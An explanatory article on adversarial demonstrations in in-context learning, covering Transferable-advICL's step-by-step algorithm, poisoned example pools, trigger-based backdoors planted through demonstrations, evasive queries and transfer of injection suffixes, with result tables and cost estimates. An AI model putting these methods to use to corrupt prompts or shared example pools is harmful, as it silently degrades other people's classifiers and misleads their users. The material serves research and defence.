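# Adversarial demonstrations that transfer to unseen inputs in in-context learning

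## In-context learning and an attacker who never sees the query

In-context learning gets a language model to do a task by putting worked examples in its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Each worked example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its label or answer. The query is the new input that follows the demonstrations and that the model must answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguished few-shot prompts, with as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100 at the time), from one-shot prompts, with a single demonstration, and zero-shot prompts, with only an instruction. A shot is one demonstration, so an 8-shot prompt contains eight.

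Because the demonstrations define the task, whoever writes them has some influence over every answer. An adversarial demonstration is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model answer queries wrongly. The attacks exploit the fact that people often write the demonstrations once and put the same ones in front of each new query. An attacker who tampers with the demonstrations therefore does not need to change the queries, or even see them. In 2023, researchers began testing whether the tampering still works on queries the attacker never saw, using models that are now old, such as GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7B. Examples in the prompt still steer newer models. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples changed how Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models answered unrelated queries.

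### How a prompt becomes a classifier

The example prompt below is for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is positive or negative. It puts three restaurant remarks from *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues) into the template that *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used for film reviews.

```
Choose sentiment from Positive or Negative.

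Review: I love this restaurant
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The food is terrible
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Delicious fish!
Sentiment:
```

The top line is the instruction. Two demonstrations follow, then the query, which uses the same template but leaves the label blank. At that blank, the model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), as it does at every other position. The experimenter compares only the scores of the permitted labels and takes the highest-scoring label as the classification.

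Wang and colleagues write the instruction and the demonstrations together as

C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), ..., s(x_N, y_N)}

where I is the instruction, x_i and y_i are the input and label of demonstration i, N is the number of demonstrations, and s is the template. The query follows as s(x_test, _), with the underscore marking the empty label. If c₁, ..., c_k are the permitted labels, the prediction is

y_test = argmax over c_k of f( V(c_k) | C, s(x_test, _) )

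Here f is the model's score for a token given everything before it, and V, the "verbalizer", assigns each label a single token to score. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Negative" into two tokens, so Wang and colleagues put a space before the word to make it one.

The score depends on the whole prompt, so an attacker can change it without touching the query. With C fixed and the query varying, the formula describes a classifier, h_C. Changing C to C′ produces a different classifier, h_C′, from the same weights. An attack on the demonstrations tries to replace h_C with a classifier that is wrong on many inputs, while keeping C′ close enough to C that nobody notices. Even without an attacker, accuracy can range from chance level to near the best known results depending on which demonstrations a prompt contains and in what order, as Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hijacking Large Language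 Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*.

### Adversarial examples, and one change for many inputs

The idea of fooling a model with a small edit is older than in-context learning. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input made by applying a perturbation to an ordinary sample so as to provoke an incorrect output. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, give the usual formula for text:

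x_adv = argmax over x′ of L(M(x′), y) − λ · d(x, x′)

The loss L measures how far the output of the model M is from the true label y, d measures how far the edited text x′ is from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. This attack is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an answer and minimises the loss on that answer plus the same penalty. Many papers replace the penalty with a hard limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget.

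The search is awkward in text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel's brightness. Instead, they can insert, delete or swap characters, replace a word with a near-synonym, or rework a sentence. An attacker with white-box access, meaning the model's weights and gradients, can compute which substitutions look promising, while one with black-box access, meaning only outputs or output scores, has to try edits and observe the results.

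An ordinary adversarial example works on one input, and the attacker must start again for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one change could work on nearly all inputs. They studied image classifiers, and looked for a single fixed pattern v, to be added to any photograph x, that would meet two conditions:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ  and  P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

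Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. The condition on the left keeps the pattern faint by limiting its size to ξ. The condition on the right requires the label to change for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images. To find v, their algorithm runs through a sample of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across the classifier's boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks the sum if it exceeds the limit. It makes several passes, until the pattern changes the label for the desired share of the sample.

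What matters here is how well such a pattern did on images outside the sample. With 10,000 sample images, the pattern for a network called CaffeNet changed the label of 93.1% of the sample and 93.3% of 50,000 validation images that had played no part in the search. Nothing was lost on the way to unseen inputs. Even 500 sample images, for a task with 1,000 classes, gave a pattern that changed more than 30% of the unseen labels on the network GoogLeNet. (The measure counts changed labels, so it can include some images that the classifier had wrong to begin with.)

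Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also noticed that networks assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes, although the algorithm was not designed to cause this. Something similar could happen with demonstrations. A demonstration set that made a model answer "Positive" every time would cause it to misclassify every negative review, including those the attacker never saw.

Wang and colleagues credit this image work as the inspiration for Transferable-advICL, their method for making reusable adversarial demonstrations. Instead of sample images, the attacker uses sample queries, which are labelled inputs from the same task that stand in for the unseen ones. The attacker looks for edits to the demonstrations that make the model fail on the sample queries, and hopes the failure carries over to unseen queries. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker with a universal image pattern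 still has to add it to every photograph, while the victim's own system puts the demonstrations before every query.

### The attacker's position

These attacks matter in practice only if someone can get altered demonstrations into other people's prompts. The simplest candidate is the author of a prompt that others copy. That author could also alter the instruction, and a plainly false instruction would cause the same harm with less effort. The main reason to edit only the demonstrations is concealment, since a user who skims the prompt will probably notice a bad instruction or a wrong label sooner than an odd word in a sample review.

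Zhou and colleagues consider a different attacker, a model publisher who supplies built-in demonstrations that users never see. A publisher could presumably also train bad behaviour into the weights, but altering the demonstrations takes less effort and leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

The third candidate has the least power and is perhaps the most realistic. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider someone who contributes to a pool of examples that other people's systems use as demonstrations. They give the example of an attacker who alters reviews of one brand so that a system retrieving those reviews gives worse answers about it. An attacker could similarly target AI agents that store records of past tasks and reuse them as examples.

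The table compares these positions. For contrast, it also includes an attack on the query itself and a backdoor planted through demonstrations (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*).

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable demonstrations (Wang and colleagues) | Characters and words in the demonstration inputs | The task, the demonstrations and labelled sample queries | Output scores for the next token |
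| Built-in demonstrations from a publisher (Zhou and colleagues) | A few tokens added to each demonstration | The task, the demonstrations and a handful of sample queries | Weights and gradients |
| Demonstrations that arrive one at a time (Chu and colleagues) | Words in the current demonstration input | The task and the distribution of its data | Described as black-box, though the search uses gradients |
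| Poisoned example pool, ICLPoison (He and colleagues) | Inputs of some or all examples in the pool | The task and part of the pool | None to the target model; full access to an open stand-in |
| For contrast: edited query, ICL-Evader (He and colleagues) | The query | The task and the query | None, not even trial runs |
| For contrast: backdoor, ICLAttack (Zhao and colleagues) | Demonstrations plus the query, or the format of both | The whole deployment | The model, though the method needs no gradients |

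The four attacks on demonstrations leave the labels, the instruction and the query unchanged. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack "clean label" when a human checker would agree with every label. Chu and colleagues keep the original labels for stealth.

The limits on text edits vary widely across the papers. Wang and colleagues require each altered input to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. ICLPoison allows five changed words, five changed characters or five added tokens per example. Chu and colleagues limit the total change across the whole sequence of demonstrations and let the attacker change some more than others. A higher success rate in one paper may therefore reflect only a looser limit.

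None of the four attackers sees the real query, and they have surprisingly little in its place. Wang and colleagues used 15 sample queries in their main experiment on reuse. Zhou and colleagues used two for sentiment and four for news topics, and ICLPoison uses only a dummy query to fill the empty slot at the end of the prompt. But all four attacks assume that the attacker knows the task. An attacker who knew only that the prompt would go to some classifier would have no basis for choosing sample queries.

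Descriptions of the attacker's access to the model can mislead. Wang and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their search needs the model's score for the correct label after each trial edit, which a service that returned only finished text would not supply. Chu and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the model's internal parameters, but both stages of their algorithm follow the gradient of the model's loss. Both statements can be true only if the gradients come from another model that the attacker controls. ICLPoison states explicitly that the attacker works on an open model and never interacts with the target.

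### How this differs from edited queries and from backdoors

In most work on adversarial text, the attacker edits the input that a model is about to classify. ICL-Evader is a recent attack of this kind on in-context learning. The attacker writes the query, typically a post that should fail a content filter, and either adds a false assurance that the text is benign, imitates the prompt's template to blur the boundary between demonstrations and query, or buries the offending passage in harmless text. The attacker needs no trial runs on the model. He et al. report success rates of up to 95.3% in sentiment analysis and 88.4% in detecting toxic text, measured as the fall in the share of such texts that the classifier catches.

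An attacker who edits queries can also succeed with little access, so the two attacks differ more in whose queries fail. Editing a query gets only that text past the filter, and the attacker must repeat the work for the next one, whereas altering the demonstrations once, in advance, spoils the answers to other people's queries, potentially all of them.

A backdoor is closer in form because it can also be placed in the demonstrations, but it depends on a trigger, a word or pattern that must appear in the query before the planted behaviour shows. In one version of ICLAttack, Zhao and colleagues insert a fixed, innocuous sentence into some of the negative demonstrations and leave their labels correct. The model then associates the sentence with the negative label. On ordinary queries from the film-review dataset SST-2, the older model OPT-6.7B scored 91.16% with clean demonstrations and 91.27%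 with poisoned ones. When the queries contained the trigger sentence, the model labelled 99.78% of the positive reviews as negative.

Query transfer is the success of an adversarial demonstration set on queries that were not used to make it. An attacker who relies on it wants the model to get ordinary queries wrong, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to get them right so that the attack stays hidden. Adversarial demonstrations are therefore easier to notice than a backdoor, but they are also easier to use, because nobody has to add a trigger to the query. A defender can check for them by running a few labelled queries through the prompt and measuring the accuracy.

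The other version of ICLAttack is near the border between the two. Its trigger is the wording of the template around some of the demonstrations, and the same wording then surrounds the user's query. This triggers the attack on every query without changing the user's own words. But the attacker must control how the system formats each query, which a contributor to an example pool could not do.

Adversarial demonstrations also fit badly into the usual division of attacks by timing. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places adversarial examples in the test phase, when a finished model receives misleading inputs, and data poisoning in the training phase, when the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. An altered demonstration acts at test time and changes no weights, but it corrupts the examples from which the model learns the task. This is probably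 why some papers on the subject use the term "adversarial attacks" and others use "poisoning".

### Four kinds of reuse

Researchers call many of these attacks "transferable", but they use the word in at least four senses. Wang and colleagues mean that the same demonstrations work on new queries. In their transferability tests, Zhou and colleagues mean that the same added tokens work in new demonstration sets and on another dataset. Chu and colleagues mean that the attack works on other models. Each kind of transfer removes one thing the attacker would otherwise have to know, but success at one does not guarantee success at another.

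The basic requirement is query transfer, meaning that the same adversarial demonstrations work across different queries. Without it, an attacker would need to know each query in advance and would have little reason to attack the demonstrations.

Whether an attack works across demonstration sets matters when the attacker cannot control which demonstrations appear together. Zhou and colleagues learned adversarial tokens on one set and appended them to others, trying three sets each from two film-review datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and success rates stayed high. An attacker who contributes examples to a pool needs stronger transfer. ICLPoison alters each example separately, and the system then draws several at random, so the attacker has never seen the set used in a given prompt.

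If adversarial demonstrations transfer between datasets for the same task, an attacker could prepare them on public data and use them against a private dataset. In the same experiments, tokens learned on Rotten Tomatoes also worked on SST-2. Both datasets consist of film reviews with the same two labels, so transfer to product reviews or customer complaints would be a harder test.

Model transfer means that adversarial demonstrations made against one model also work on another. An attacker who writes a shared prompt needs it whenever users choose the model, and one who contributes to a pool almost always needs it. The image work gave early reason to expect some transfer. The universal pattern made for the network VGG-19 changed 77.8% of labels on that network and between 53.6% and 73.5% on five others. Poisoned examples that He and colleagues made on Llama2-7B lowered GPT-4's accuracy by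 about ten points, a far smaller drop than on Llama2-7B itself.

More recent evidence on transfer between models comes from attacks that plant text in the material an AI agent reads, so it bears only indirectly on demonstrations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports on adversarial suffixes, which are short strings found by a gradient-based search. The researchers optimised them on the small open model Qwen3-4B and then tried them on seven other models, using 20 pairs of tasks and keeping only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. Suffixes made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Universal suffixes, made to work across tasks, succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B. Both kinds largely failed outside the Qwen family. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash,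 on which universal suffixes succeeded only 7.7% of the time. Within a model family, then, text optimised to work across tasks also seems to transfer better between models.

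## Making demonstrations that work on unseen queries: the 2023 experiment

Wang and colleagues built their reusable attack, Transferable-advICL, from a simpler one called advICL. In advICL, the attacker knows the query and its correct answer and edits the demonstrations until the model gets that query wrong. Transferable-advICL runs the same search against a sample of queries, one after another, and keeps the edits only if they hurt the model's performance across the sample. In *Fooling GPT with adversarial in-context examples for text classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues also attacked demonstrations, and report that slight edits lowered performance by up to 50%.

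### Attacking one known query

The attacker starts with a demonstration set C, a query x and its true label y. advICL edits the demonstration inputs to lower the model's score for the true label, f_y(C, x), until another label scores higher. Wang and colleagues implemented advICL in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit whose attacks normally edit the text being classified, and added a mask so that only the demonstration inputs can change. The settings also prevent the search from changing common function words or editing the same word twice.

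The attack runs as follows.

1. Delete each word w of the demonstrations in turn, and record how far the true label's score falls: D_w = f_y(C, x) − f_y(C without w, x). Sort the words so that the largest fall comes first.
2. Take the first word on the list and try four edits: insert a character, delete a character, swap characters, or swap the whole word for another. Keep the edit that lowers the true label's score the most.
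3. Compare the altered demonstration input with its original. Their cosine similarity has to stay above 0.8.
4. If the model now gives a wrong answer, stop. Otherwise go on to the next word.

The search is greedy, so it never revisits a word once it has settled it. It also ranks the words only once, on the unedited demonstrations, although every edit may change which words matter. A more thorough search under the same limit could only do better, so advICL's success rates are a lower bound on what edits of this size can achieve. Step 3 is slightly unclear, because in the pseudocode the attack fails as soon as one edit breaks the similarity limit, whereas the paper's text describes a search that chooses only among edits within the limit.

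In one published example, LLaMA-7B classifies encyclopaedia entries by topic, and the query is about an English footballer. With four clean demonstrations, the model answered "Athlete" with 89% probability. advICL then altered the word "River" in an entry about a Romanian river, the word "plant" in an entry about a Madagascan shrub, and a musician's surname in an entry about a record. After these changes, the model answered "Artist" with 48% probability. The altered words are unrelated to football, and a reader would take them for typing errors.

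The limit in step 3 applies to each demonstration separately. TextBugger, the 2018 attack that advICL adapts, compares the whole text before and after the changes. That comparison is too lenient for a long prompt, because the unchanged parts keep the overall similarity high even when one review has become nonsense. Wang and colleagues asked human annotators which of the successfully attacked film-review prompts were still coherent, grammatical and fluent. Under the whole-text limit, 65% to 74% of the prompts passed, depending on the number of shots, compared with 88% to 90% under the separate limits.

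Across all the tasks, the pass rate for advICL on LLaMA-7B was between 88% and 96%, which is good evidence that the edits are slight. However, the annotators gave no pass rate for unedited prompts, which would have shown how many of the failures the attack caused. They also checked only advICL's output, not the reusable demonstrations, which go through many more edits.

The results were less favourable on perplexity, an automatic measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity rose in ten of the twelve settings, and on eight-shot film reviews it went from 10.21 to 16.53.

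### How often the single-query attack worked

Wang and colleagues attacked three models: GPT2-XL from 2019, LLaMA-7B from early 2023, and Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on conversations with ChatGPT. The models performed four classification tasks: classifying film reviews (SST-2), sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia), sorting questions by six types of answer (TREC), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). For each test query, the researchers drew demonstrations at random from the training data, and they averaged the results over five draws.

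The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the percentage of the model's originally correct answers that became wrong after the attack.

| Task | Shots | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 1 | 80.88 | 59.39 | 48.16 |
| DBpedia | 4 | 98.79 | 91.33 | 88.21 |
| DBpedia | 8 | 99.38 | 97.72 | 96.14 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 14.13 | 41.90 | 28.07 |
| SST-2 | 4 | 61.60 | 44.01 | 45.25 |
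| SST-2 | 8 | 82.15 | 56.42 | 67.08 |
| TREC | 1 | 25.16 | 41.95 | 32.68 |
| TREC | 4 | 61.15 | 78.43 | 79.08 |
| TREC | 8 | 76.12 | 90.75 | 79.40 |
| RTE | 1 | 63.30 | 77.63 | 57.90 |
| RTE | 4 | 92.60 | 99.66 | 91.93 |
| RTE | 8 | 97.70 | 100.00 | 99.11 |

Attack success rose with the number of shots for every model on every task. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as demonstrations are added, even though more demonstrations usually improve accuracy. But at least part of the rise occurs because the edit limit applies to each demonstration. An attacker with eight demonstrations may change about eight times as much text as an attacker with one, and has many more words to choose from. The experiment did not hold the total amount of editing fixed as the number of shots grew, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

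Some of the high rates also come from models whose accuracy was already not far above chance. When a model is this unsure, a small change to the demonstrations is enough to change its answer. GPT2-XL with one shot answered 20.0% of the TREC questions correctly, where guessing among the six types would give about 17%. LLaMA-7B with eight shots scored 61.8% on RTE, where guessing would give 50%.

On RTE, a true-or-false task, advICL brought LLaMA-7B's eight-shot accuracy down to 0.0%. To get every answer wrong, an attack must change some answers from "True" to "False" and others from "False" to "True". advICL could do this because it made a new set of demonstrations for each query. A single fixed set has to cause both changes, which is much harder.

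The attack's success also depended on the template. Wang and colleagues repeated the film-review test with a simpler template that contains only the review and the label. With eight shots, the success rate on LLaMA-7B was 87.05%, against 56.42% with the original template. They take this as a sign that the attack is stable across templates. It did work with both, but the rates differed by about 30 points, so a success rate measured with one template is a poor predictor of the rate with another.

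### From one query to a sample of queries

An attacker cannot run advICL without seeing the query. Transferable-advICL instead uses k labelled sample queries and proceeds in rounds.

1. Draw k sample queries at random, keeping only those that the model classifies correctly with the clean demonstrations.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Take the first sample query and attack it with advICL's ranking and edits. Start from the current demonstration set C′, which already contains any edits kept so far. Call the result C_i.
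4. Run all k sample queries with C_i. If the model gets fewer of them right than it did with C′, C_i becomes the new C′. If not, throw C_i away.
5. Do the same for the remaining sample queries, then shuffle again and start another round. Stop after R rounds, or earlier if the model gets every sample query wrong.

Step 1 filters out queries that the model already gets wrong because they provide no information for the attack. Shuffling changes the order of the attacks each round, which lowers the risk that the search gets stuck on a set that no single further attack can improve.

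Step 4 is the main difference from the image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which adds each new change to the running total without checking how it affects the images already processed. Pixel changes are small and add up fairly smoothly, but a word edit can undo the effect of an earlier one, so Transferable-advICL tests each new set on the whole sample before keeping it.

Two similarity limits constrain the edits. One compares each altered demonstration with its version before the latest edit, and the other compares it with the clean original so that small edits cannot add up to a large change. If an edit breaks either limit, the algorithm undoes it and stops working on that sample query, but still puts the partly edited set through step 4. Wang and colleagues do not state the value of the second limit, so it is unclear how far the finished demonstrations may lie from the originals.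 Unfortunately, the annotators did not see the finished demonstrations.

### One round with three queries

Suppose the task is to label restaurant remarks, and the attacker has drawn three sample queries (invented here for illustration):

- A: "The soup arrived cold." (Negative)
- B: "We are coming back next week." (Positive)
- C: "Overpriced and far too loud." (Negative)

The model gets all three right with the clean demonstrations, as step 1 requires. After shuffling, the order happens to be A, B, C.

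| Step | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C | Correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations | Negative | Positive | Negative | 3 of 3 | Starting point |
| Attack on A | Positive | Positive | Negative | 2 of 3 | Keep |
| Attack on B | Negative | Negative | Negative | 2 of 3 | Discard |
| Attack on C | Positive | Positive | Positive | 1 of 3 | Keep |

The attack on A makes A wrong and doesn't change the other two answers, so accuracy falls and the algorithm keeps the new set of demonstrations. The attack on B starts from that set. It pushes the model towards "Negative", which makes B wrong but A right again. The edits achieve advICL's goal, but the number of correct answers is still two, so the algorithm discards them. The attack on C therefore starts from the set made for A. It makes C wrong and leaves A wrong, so the algorithm keeps the edits.

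By the end of the round, the demonstrations make the model answer "Positive" to every query. In the next round, an attack on B can succeed only if it changes the model's answer on B to "Negative" without also correcting its answer on A or C. This requirement tends to rule out edits that work against only one query, leaving those that mislead the model about many.

The prose and pseudocode descriptions of the algorithm differ on whether to keep the edits made against B. In the prose, a new set must lower accuracy, but in the pseudocode a tie is enough, so the edits would stay and the attack on C would start from them. (The pseudocode calls this quantity "ASR", but it must be accuracy on the sample, because it starts at 1 and the search drives it towards 0.) Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good sets, which may help it out of a dead end, but it also uses up part of the permitted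 drift on edits that don't lower accuracy.

### Results on unseen queries

Wang and colleagues tested transfer on LLaMA-7B alone, with 15 sample queries and three rounds. They took a number of adversarial demonstration sets, ran every test query with every set, and averaged the accuracy over all the pairs. They did the same with the clean version of each set. The transfer attack success rate, or TASR, is the relative fall between the two averages:

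TASR = (average clean accuracy − average attack accuracy) / average clean accuracy

For comparison, they ran the same test on advICL's demonstrations, although each set had been made against a single query. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Shots | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, advICL | TASR, advICL | Accuracy, Transferable-advICL | TASR, Transferable-advICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
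| DBpedia | 1 | 63.18 | 44.37 | 29.77 | 17.09 | 72.95 |
| DBpedia | 4 | 75.81 | 51.53 | 32.03 | 16.87 | 77.45 |
| DBpedia | 8 | 78.55 | 52.66 | 32.96 | 21.74 | 72.32 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 66.60 | 72.02 | −8.14 | 56.30 | 15.47 |
| SST-2 | 4 | 82.60 | 63.86 | 22.68 | 55.53 | 32.77 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 93.65 | 71.36 | 23.80 | 55.30 | 40.95 |
| TREC | 1 | 55.38 | 55.09 | 0.52 | 43.38 | 21.67 |
| TREC | 4 | 52.25 | 49.94 | 4.42 | 30.99 | 40.69 |
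| TREC | 8 | 59.40 | 54.31 | 8.57 | 29.65 | 50.08 |
| RTE | 1 | 66.67 | 66.75 | −0.12 | 53.30 | 20.05 |
| RTE | 4 | 65.30 | 63.91 | 2.13 | 56.27 | 13.83 |
| RTE | 8 | 63.89 | 65.31 | −2.22 | 57.72 | 9.66 |

(The accuracies for DBpedia with four shots give a TASR of 77.75%, so the printed 77.45% is probably a slip. One sentence in the paper also swaps the two TASR figures for DBpedia with eight shots, but the accuracies confirm the order shown here.)

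Transferable-advICL's demonstrations led to lower accuracy on unseen queries than advICL's in all twelve settings. On DBpedia with eight shots, Transferable-advICL reduced accuracy from 78.55% to 21.74%, while advICL reduced it to 52.66%. On RTE with eight shots, Transferable-advICL reduced accuracy by only about six points, and advICL slightly raised it.

RTE was the task on which advICL never failed in the single-query tests at eight shots, but it was also the task on which neither attack transferred well. Success against a known query is therefore a poor guide to success against unseen ones. The model was so close to guessing on RTE that almost any edit could change one answer, but a fixed set of demonstrations could not lower its accuracy much further. TASR alone does not show this limit.

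On film reviews, accuracy under Transferable-advICL was between 55% and 57% regardless of the number of shots, while clean accuracy ranged from 66.60% to 93.65%. The demonstrations may have pushed the model towards one label, as in the soup example, since about half of the reviews would then still be classified correctly. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues do not break the errors down by label.

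The reusable attack's TASR rose with the number of shots on SST-2 and TREC, fell on RTE, and peaked at four shots on DBpedia. The claim that extra demonstrations make a model easier to attack therefore holds for only two of the four tasks in the transfer table, though it holds throughout the single-query table.

advICL's edits improved accuracy on unseen queries in three settings, most clearly on SST-2 with one shot, where it rose from 66.60% to 72.02%. A single demonstration can show only one of the two labels, and it may well bias the model towards that label. If so, damaging the demonstration would reduce the bias and improve the answers to other queries.

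advICL's sets also act as a rough control. They contain the same kinds of edits, chosen with the same care, but against only one query. If typing errors in the demonstrations were enough to spoil the model's answers, these sets should have done about as much harm as the reusable ones. On TREC and RTE they did almost none, so the sampling procedure must account for most of the damage there. The comparison is not quite fair, because Transferable-advICL may attack the same demonstrations up to 45 times and so probably changes more of the text. A set with the same number of random typing errors would have been a better control.

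### How firm the averages are

Wang and colleagues write that they drew the test queries "exclusively from S", the set of sample queries used to make the attack, but they must mean that the test excluded S. Step 1 removes every sample query that the model gets wrong with clean demonstrations, so clean accuracy on S would be 100%. The table reports clean accuracy between 52% and 94%.

More seriously, the paper doesn't report the size of the test. It averages accuracy over N_adv demonstration sets and N_test test queries but gives no value for either, and the transfer table has no error margins. The number of demonstration sets matters most, because accuracy depends heavily on which demonstrations a prompt contains. Running thousands of queries through a handful of sets would not average out that variation.

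The figures in an earlier draft of the paper differ substantially from the final ones. Wang and colleagues had not yet devised the reusable attack. They took advICL demonstration sets that had fooled LLaMA-7B on their original query and tried them on the other test queries. With one shot on SST-2, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 75.3% in the draft, whereas the same attack in the same setting raised accuracy in the final table. With eight shots on DBpedia, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 75.1% in the draft, which is a TASR of about 14%, compared with 33% in the final table.

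The experimenters chose the demonstration sets differently in the two tests, keeping only successful attacks in the draft, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the clean accuracies also differ, at 89.8% and 66.60% for one-shot SST-2. Averages that shift by more than twenty points between drafts suggest that each rested on few demonstration sets. The small differences in the final table, such as those between advICL and clean demonstrations on RTE, are therefore probably noise. The gap of about 40 points between the two attacks on DBpedia is less likely to be noise, especially as it appears at all three numbers of shots.

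Wang and colleagues also do not report how far accuracy fell on the 15 sample queries themselves. For universal image patterns, the success rate on unseen images almost exactly matched the rate on the sample. Without the sample figure for demonstrations, we can't tell whether the results on RTE were modest because the search failed even on its own sample, or because the edits worked on the sample but did not transfer to unseen queries.

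### The number of sample queries and rounds

Wang and colleagues varied k while holding R at three, again on LLaMA-7B. With more sample queries, accuracy on unseen queries was lower and results varied less from one attack to the next. Both effects follow from the acceptance rule, because the query under attack counts towards the decision to keep its own edits. With three sample queries, flipping that one query lowers accuracy on the sample by a third, so the edits are kept unless they correct the answer to another query. With 15, the edits may raise or lower accuracy on 14 other queries, so the decision depends much more on the edits' general effect. With only one sample query, the procedure is practically the same as advICL.

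Fifteen sample queries is still a small number, just over one for each of DBpedia's 14 categories, yet the attack transferred best on DBpedia. An attacker who knows the task could write that many labelled examples by hand in a few minutes, so a shortage of sample queries would not protect against the attack.

In the other test, they held k at 15 and varied the number of rounds. Accuracy on unseen queries fell as the rounds increased and levelled off at around three rounds. They recommend three as a balance between effect and effort. Accuracy may have levelled off because the search had used up the permitted drift, or because no attack on a single query could improve the set any further. A looser limit on drift would help in the first case, and a search that changes several words at once would help in the second.

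### What the attack costs and requires

Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is its running time, because an attacker without gradients has to find good edits by trial and error. They do not report how many model calls an attack takes, but the algorithm allows an estimate. Let W be the number of different words in the demonstrations. Ranking them takes W + 1 calls, one for the intact prompt and one for each deletion. Each word the search edits takes four more calls, if every type of edit yields one candidate. A single advICL attack needs between W + 5 calls, if editing the first word succeeds, and 5W + 1, if the search goes through every word.

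Transferable-advICL adds k calls after each attack to test the new set on the whole sample. The total over R rounds lies between

R · k · (W + 5 + k)  and  R · k · (5W + 1 + k)

With k = 15, R = 3 and demonstrations that contain 100 different words, building the reusable set takes between 5,400 and about 23,200 calls, or fewer if the model gets every sample query wrong before the third round. Attacking one known query in the same prompt takes between 105 and 501 calls. The reusable set therefore takes about as many calls as fifty single-query attacks, and the attacker then needs no more calls, however many queries the victim runs. For short prompts and a model of this size, that many calls cost little.

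The need for access to the model's output scores is the tighter constraint. Removing one word from a demonstration seldom changes the answer, so without scores nearly every deletion would look the same, and the search could not distinguish important words from unimportant ones. An attacker could run the search on an open model and hope that the result worked on the real target, but Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between models.

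The researchers tested query transfer only on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that is now more than three years old. Later results for this style of attack are weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that a reduced version, limited to adjacent-key typos, lowered the newer LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on film reviews by less than ten points.

The restriction to classification is easier to remove. All four of the 2023 tasks ask for one label from a short list, so the search has a single score to lower. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, applied greedy edits to demonstrations for programming tasks, some of which require the model to generate its output. Their method, DICE, renames local variables in the example code without changing how the program behaves, and repeatedly queries the model to find the most harmful names.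 They report success rates of up to 50.02% on classification and a fall of up to 61.72% in average scores for generation.

DICE starts from the user's query and picks demonstrations that resemble it. The attacker supplies these demonstrations, using a tool that receives each query before it edits anything. Ge and colleagues designed the edits to work on other queries too, but an attacker who already has the query needs transfer much less than one who must finish the demonstrations in advance.

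## How transfer is measured and what the scores mean

Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.72% for advICL against LLaMA-7B on DBpedia with eight shots. In the introduction to their paper, they give a success rate of 72.32% for reusable demonstrations in the same setting, but in the results section they label this figure TASR, not ASR. The two percentages come from different formulas, so they don't show that the attack keeps about three quarters of its strength on unseen queries.

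### Attack success rate and the relative fall in accuracy

Suppose someone runs the same test queries twice, once with clean demonstrations and once with an adversarial set, and sorts the queries into four groups.

| | Right with adversarial set | Wrong with adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| Right with clean set | a | b |
| Wrong with clean set | c | d |

The attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, is

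ASR = b / (a + b)

For a single demonstration set, the relative fall in accuracy that TASR measures comes to

TASR = (b − c) / (a + b)

The difference is c, the wrong answers that the adversarial set happens to correct. In the single-query tests c is effectively zero, because advICL has no correct answer to flip when the model already gets the query wrong. The published figures fit this. On SST-2 with eight shots, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 40.2%, a relative fall of 56.4%, which is close to the reported ASR of 56.42%.

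A fixed demonstration set goes in front of every query, including those the model previously got wrong. If the set corrects more answers than it spoils, TASR is negative. This happened with advICL's sets on one-shot SST-2, where accuracy rose from 66.60% to 72.02%. A negative TASR doesn't rule out transfer, although Wang and colleagues conclude that such edits do not transfer at all. The net gain of 5.42 points could mean that the edits corrected 5.42% of the answers and spoiled none, or that they corrected 25.42% and spoiled 20%, in which case their ASR on unseen queries would be 30%.

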